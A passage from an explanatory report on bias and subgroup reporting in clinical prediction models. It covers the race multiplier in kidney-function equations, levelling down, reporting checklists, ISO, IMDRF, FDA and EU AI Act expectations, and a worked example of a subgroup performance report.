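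When a non-Black patient's estimated kidney function was 19, a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level got an estimate of 22. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so the multiplier for Black patients could delay when they started.

Critics objected that race is a social category, which patients report or staff guess, and that it covers people of very different ancestry and build. There was only weak evidence for many doctors' explanation that greater muscle mass caused the higher creatinine. A correction based on a group's average can also be wrong for an individual. Defenders replied that the multiplier came from measurements and that dropping it would make the estimates less accurate for Black patients.

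In 2021, Inker and colleagues tested both arguments by comparing estimates from several equations with direct measurements of kidney function. The table gives the median error, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

| | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
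| New equation, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The defenders were right that simply dropping the multiplier increased the error for Black patients. But the original equation also overestimated their kidney function. The new equation spreads the error more evenly, but it is less accurate for non-Black patients. That year, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new equation for all US laboratories.

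The new equation is biased for both groups by the standard of calibration, but in opposite directions. The errors are nearly equal in size but differ in their consequences. Underestimating kidney function can lead to an earlier referral or a place on the transplant list, but it can also lead a doctor to withhold a useful drug or reduce its dose. Overestimating it can delay treatment for kidney disease. Whether the new equation helps a particular patient therefore depends on which decision the estimate affects.

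A better option is to measure more of what race was a proxy for. Cystatin C, a protein in the blood, also indicates kidney function and depends less on muscle than creatinine does. Inker and colleagues found that equations combining the two, without race, were more accurate and had smaller differences between groups. Like other new measurements, cystatin C reduces noise that rebalancing the data or changing the threshold cannot remove. A skin cancer tool could similarly use measured skin pigment instead of race.

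The new kidney equation still includes sex, as PREVENT does. Sex, too, is partly a stand-in, in this case for hormones, body size and muscle, so it can give misleading results for patients who are unusual in those respects. But medical records usually record sex more reliably than race, and its links to creatinine and heart disease are better established. The objection to using race as an input therefore doesn't automatically apply to sex.

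### Levelling down

A developer can also achieve equality by making a model worse for the group it serves better. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell analysed this problem, known as levelling down, in *The unfairness of fair machine learning* (2023).

In the running example, raising group A's threshold from 50% to 83% would lower its sensitivity from 62% to group B's 32%. The model that uses group membership would then miss 483 more ill people in group A and raise 246 fewer false alarms there, while nothing would change in group B. This model would get a perfect score on a measure based only on the sensitivity gap between the groups.

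*FairLLaVA* includes a real example of a misleadingly small gap. On a measure of the clinical accuracy of generated reports, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of 2 points between racial groups, compared with 10 for the debiased model. But Qwen2.5-7B's average score was only 16, while the debiased model's was 34. Bhosale and colleagues therefore divide average performance by one plus the gap. This penalises a uniformly poor model, but the combined number may not show which group gained and which lost.

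Equalising error rates by making predictions worse can also treat individuals arbitrarily. When the researchers in the criminal justice study equalised false positive rates by making risk estimates for Black defendants less precise, the people the model then selected for detention were not the riskiest. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* describes them as "simply unlucky". In a clinic, the same method would send some low-risk patients for tests in place of patients who needed them more.

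A gap can be narrowed without levelling down. Training methods often enforce equality without specifying which group should gain, but a developer can specify this. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of performance for every group. If the minimum sensitivity were 60%, group A's threshold could stay at 50%, and group B's would fall to 19%. The model would then find 28 more of group B's 100 ill people and raise 64 more false alarms in that group, while nobody in group A would be worse off.

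Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a false alarm is, as with any threshold. A minimum is also hard to verify for a small group. With only 100 ill people from group B to test on, the developer couldn't be sure the group had reached the minimum.

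## Reporting the imbalance

A developer who can't or chooses not to close a gap between groups can still report it. Reporting it doesn't require agreement on whether a real difference in prevalence is bias, or on which quantity should be equal. A statistician who would leave the data alone and a fairness researcher who would rebalance them can both publish how many ill people came from each group and how many of them the model found. Research guidelines, device standards and regulators' documents now all call for some of this information, but most are voluntary.

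### What researchers should publish

Collins and colleagues wrote the TRIPOD+AI checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. They don't tell researchers how to build one, so a study can follow the checklist whether or not it corrects an imbalance. Six of the checklist's 52 parts matter most here:

| Item | What authors should report | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| 5a | How representative the data are | A random sample of the population |
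| 8a | Whether they assessed the outcome consistently across groups | Yes, and every label is correct |
| 13 | Any correction for class imbalance, the reason for it, and any recalibration afterwards | No correction |
| 20b | Differences between key demographic groups | Prevalence of 20% in A and 5% in B |
| 21 | The number of people and of outcome events in each analysis | 10,000 people, 1,700 of them ill |
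| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including in key subgroups | Results for A and B separately |

Item 8a can reveal a labelling difference, such as a troponin test that misses more heart attacks in women. Item 13 applies only to developers who corrected an imbalance. Those who didn't would describe the imbalance under items 5a and 20b.

Authors could satisfy item 21 of the checklist by writing "1,700 ill people" without saying that only 100 of them came from group B. The separate checklist for abstracts has no item on subgroups, so an abstract could give a single sensitivity of 60% for a model that finds 62% of ill people in group A and 32% in group B.

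*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives readers 34 questions for assessing a prediction model and the study behind it. Two of them cover whether developers who corrected for class imbalance recalibrated the model afterwards, and whether they tested it on data without the correction. Ma and colleagues' accuracy figures, which come from four equal cells, would fail the second question. So would Welvaars and colleagues' results, if the researchers rebalanced the data before setting test patients aside.

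Like other statisticians, Moons and colleagues distinguish bias from imprecision, so they would call the sensitivity estimate for group B imprecise but not biased. They use "algorithmic bias" for predictions that benefit or disadvantage a group "without a justified reason". A physiological difference might be a justified reason, but the developer would have to argue that it is.

Many developers train models on data that others collected, and can report only what the collectors recorded. The STANDING Together recommendations, which Alderman and colleagues published in December 2024, therefore include 18 for people who document health datasets and 11 for people who use them. Collectors should describe which groups are in the data, which are missing and why, and any known sources of bias. Users should identify groups for whom a model might work less well and report how it performs for them.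 Without such documentation, a developer who uses the merged heart disease files could mistake a difference between hospitals for a biological difference between the sexes.

### What manufacturers should tell users

ISO 14971, an international standard on medical device risks, requires manufacturers to tell users about significant risks that remain in a finished device. ISO's *Medical devices*, the August 2025 draft of a companion document on machine learning (ISO 24971-2), applies this to patient groups. Clause 8.2 gives the example of a manufacturer that chooses training data from specific groups, which makes the device work differently for other groups. The clause adds, "Information on such differences should be disclosed."

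A manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the clause excludes a gap caused by physiology just because nobody chose the patients selectively. The draft gives the choice of patients only as an example, and the preceding sentence covers differences in performance generally.

The draft also allows a manufacturer to restrict a device's intended use because of such differences. In August 2025, this passage was in the part on controlling risks. The second draft, released in February (ISO, 2026), moved it to the part on defining the intended use, which comes earlier in the process. A manufacturer who follows that order will consider the device's limits from the start instead of adding a warning at the end.

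ISO published the finished specification in June 2026. It doesn't apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a program that writes chest X-ray reports. In *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), NSF, a certification and consulting organisation, finds that boundary unclear for devices that combine several kinds of model. NSF also notes that the specification raises the question of sample size for patient populations but doesn't explain how to determine it. The specification therefore gives manufacturers little help in deciding whether 20 ill people from a group are enough for a test or whether they need 200.

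One of the ten principles in *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (IMDRF, 2025) is that users should receive clear information about a model's performance in appropriate subgroups, the data behind it and its known limitations. The regulators' forum is more specific in its April 2026 draft on the life cycle of AI devices, which calls for data that represent both people with a disease and people without it. For skin cancer, that would include harmless lesions on dark skin as well as melanomas.

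The draft also covers groups that are hard to recruit. If a manufacturer can't reasonably achieve adequate representation, it should document the limitation and explain to users how it might affect performance. It should also reduce the risk, for example by testing the device at the hospitals that will use it or by labelling it cautiously. Even if a model doesn't need patients' age and sex as inputs, the manufacturer may want to collect them so that users can see how well the model works for each group.

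After a device goes on sale, IMDRF suggests tracking its performance by subgroup where feasible, and deciding in advance how large a gap should prompt an investigation. For a small group, that threshold would have to allow for chance, or random variation would trigger many unnecessary investigations. IMDRF says the draft is neither regulation nor guidance, and each country can decide which parts to adopt.

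### Rules in the United States and the European Union

The FDA set out similar expectations in January 2025, in a draft guidance called *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers describe the patients in their training and test data, and report performance by subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. It also suggests a model card, a short summary of what a model does, how developers tested it and what its limits are. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, even once it's final.

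The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding. Article 10 requires the data behind high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be relevant and "sufficiently representative". Developers must also examine the data for gaps and for biases likely to affect health and safety. The wording leaves open whether a sample that mirrors the population is representative enough when it contains few ill people from one group. Article 10 also refers to the groups the system is intended for, which supports checking that each group has enough data.

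Article 10 is about data, so complying with it doesn't by itself show doctors how well a device works. Article 13 requires instructions for use, which must include performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Under the original timetable, these rules would apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028, and a month later it proposed that most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to medical devices. As of December 2026, device manufacturers don't yet have to comply with Article 10.

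### A report for the running example

A useful report can be short. Suppose the developer tests the model that knows the group on a second random sample of 10,000 people with the same make-up as the first. The threshold is 50%, and the results come out exactly as expected. The text of the report could read:

> This model estimates a person's risk of the disease from a test score and the person's group. The developers trained it on a random sample of 10,000 people and tested it on another, without rebalancing either sample. The disease is four times as common in group A as in group B. Everyone had the same diagnostic examination, so unequal access to care is unlikely to explain the difference. The developers presume the cause is physiological. At a threshold of 50%, the model misses about two thirds of ill people in group B and more than a third in group A, so a negative result does not rule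 out the disease in either group.

A table would follow, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people tested | 1,600 | 100 |
| Healthy people tested | 6,400 | 1,900 |
| Prevalence | 20% (19.1–20.9%) | 5% (4.1–6.0%) |
| Average predicted risk | 20% | 5% |
| Sensitivity | 62% (60–64%) | 32% (24–42%) |
| False positive rate | 4.5% (4.0–5.1%) | 0.7% (0.4–1.2%) |
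| Positive predictive value | 77% (75–80%) | 71% (57–82%) |
| Share of people called negative who are ill | 9.0% (8.4–9.7%) | 3.5% (2.8–4.4%) |
| AUROC | 0.92 (0.91–0.93) | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |

The interval for sensitivity is 18 percentage points wide in group B and 5 points wide in group A. The 100 ill people in group B are still enough to show that the gap in sensitivity is real, because the estimated difference is 30 points, with an interval from roughly 20 to 40. The equal AUROCs suggest that the gap comes from prevalence and the shared threshold.

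Comparing the average predicted risk with prevalence is a simple check of calibration. In group B, the average prediction of 5% falls within the interval for the true prevalence. A calibration plot could reveal errors that cancel out in the average. For group B, however, the plot would be rough at the upper end, because only 45 people have a predicted risk of 50% or more.

Many developers have only one sample and set aside a fifth of it for testing. Group B would have 20 ill people in the test. If the model detected six of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be 15% to 52%. If it detected nine, its sensitivity would be 45%, and the 17-point gap from group A would not be statistically significant. An author could then write that performance "did not differ significantly" between the groups, and a reader without the counts might take this as evidence that the model worked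 equally well in both.

A report should state the presumed cause of the imbalance because readers can't work it out from the other numbers. The closest TRIPOD+AI item, 3c, covers known health inequalities between groups, but authors could satisfy it without explaining why prevalence differs in their own data. Stating the cause and the evidence for it lets others check the assumption. For example, a hospital that knows many ill people in group B never reach its clinic would have reason to doubt that the model's risk estimates apply to its area.

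### What developers report in practice

Few developers publish this much. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) covers the public summaries of 692 devices the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the people studied, and 82% didn't give their age.

*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) covers 903 devices. The device summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those studies, 29% provided sex-specific data and 23% addressed age groups, which is 16% and 13% of all 903 devices.

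These figures may understate how much manufacturers test, since a company can give the FDA results that the public summary leaves out. But doctors and hospitals usually can't see those results. Both audits cover devices authorised before the FDA's 2025 draft, so they can't show whether newer expectations have changed what companies publish.

Academic papers have a similar record. Of the 60 heart disease papers that Straw and colleagues read in full, three reported differences in performance between the sexes. Researchers can report results by skin tone only if someone recorded it. Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) reviewed 70 studies of skin images in *Lack of Transparency and Potential Bias in Artificial Intelligence Data Sets and Algorithms*, and only seven gave any information on skin tone for at least one of their datasets.

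Most of these papers appeared before TRIPOD+AI. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a scoring system for how completely new studies follow the checklist, which should make it easier to see whether reporting improves. A study could still score highly overall without reporting results by subgroup, because these are only a small part of the checklist.

### Does disclosure help patients?

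A critic could say that disclosure only passes the developer's problem on to doctors. If the model misses a woman's disease, instructions that list its sensitivity for her group as 32% don't help her. Her doctor can't retrain the model and may have only a few minutes to see her. IMDRF itself lists information overload among the risks of AI devices, and warns that complex outputs without a clear explanation can hinder decisions, especially in an emergency.

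ISO's ranking of risk controls supports the critic. Manufacturers should first try to make the design safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information for users. By this ranking, a manufacturer that could recruit more patients or choose a better threshold shouldn't settle for a warning.

Doctors may also draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate figure. In group B, only 3.5% of people with a negative result are ill, compared with 9.0% in group A, because the disease is less common in group B. But a doctor who is told only the model's sensitivity, that it finds 62% of ill people in group A and 32% in group B, might trust a negative result less in group B and order extra tests for the wrong patients. Manufacturers can check for such misunderstandings before a device goes on sale, and both ISO and IMDRF suggest testing whether users understand the information.

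Disclosure is more useful when someone acts on it before a patient arrives. A hospital that wants to screen group B can see from the report that this model misses two thirds of cases at a threshold of 50%. The hospital can then choose another test or ask the manufacturer for a lower threshold. At a threshold of 10%, the model would find 73% of ill people in group B, and 1.5% of the group's members with a negative result would be ill.

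The manufacturer could also restrict the device to group A. This would prevent false reassurance in group B, but the 32 ill people the model detects there would lose a chance of diagnosis. A narrower limit would often be better. For example, doctors could be allowed to act on a positive result in group B but not to rule out the disease after a negative one. This would keep most of the benefit and address the weakness shown in the report.

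Reporting the number of ill people can also guide data collection. To measure group B's sensitivity to within 5 percentage points, the developer would need about 330 ill people from the group, 230 more than in the test. This gives hospitals and funders a more definite target than a general statement that group B is under-represented. A regulator can also require a developer to collect missing data, as the FDA did when it ordered further tests of DermaSensor in groups where melanoma is rare.

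Several hospitals could also reach the target together. If four hospitals each tested the same model on 100 ill people from group B, their combined results would give its sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points, provided their patients were similar enough to pool. Each hospital would have to publish how many ill people from the group it tested and how many of them the model identified, because statements that performance did not differ significantly cannot be combined into an estimate of sensitivity.
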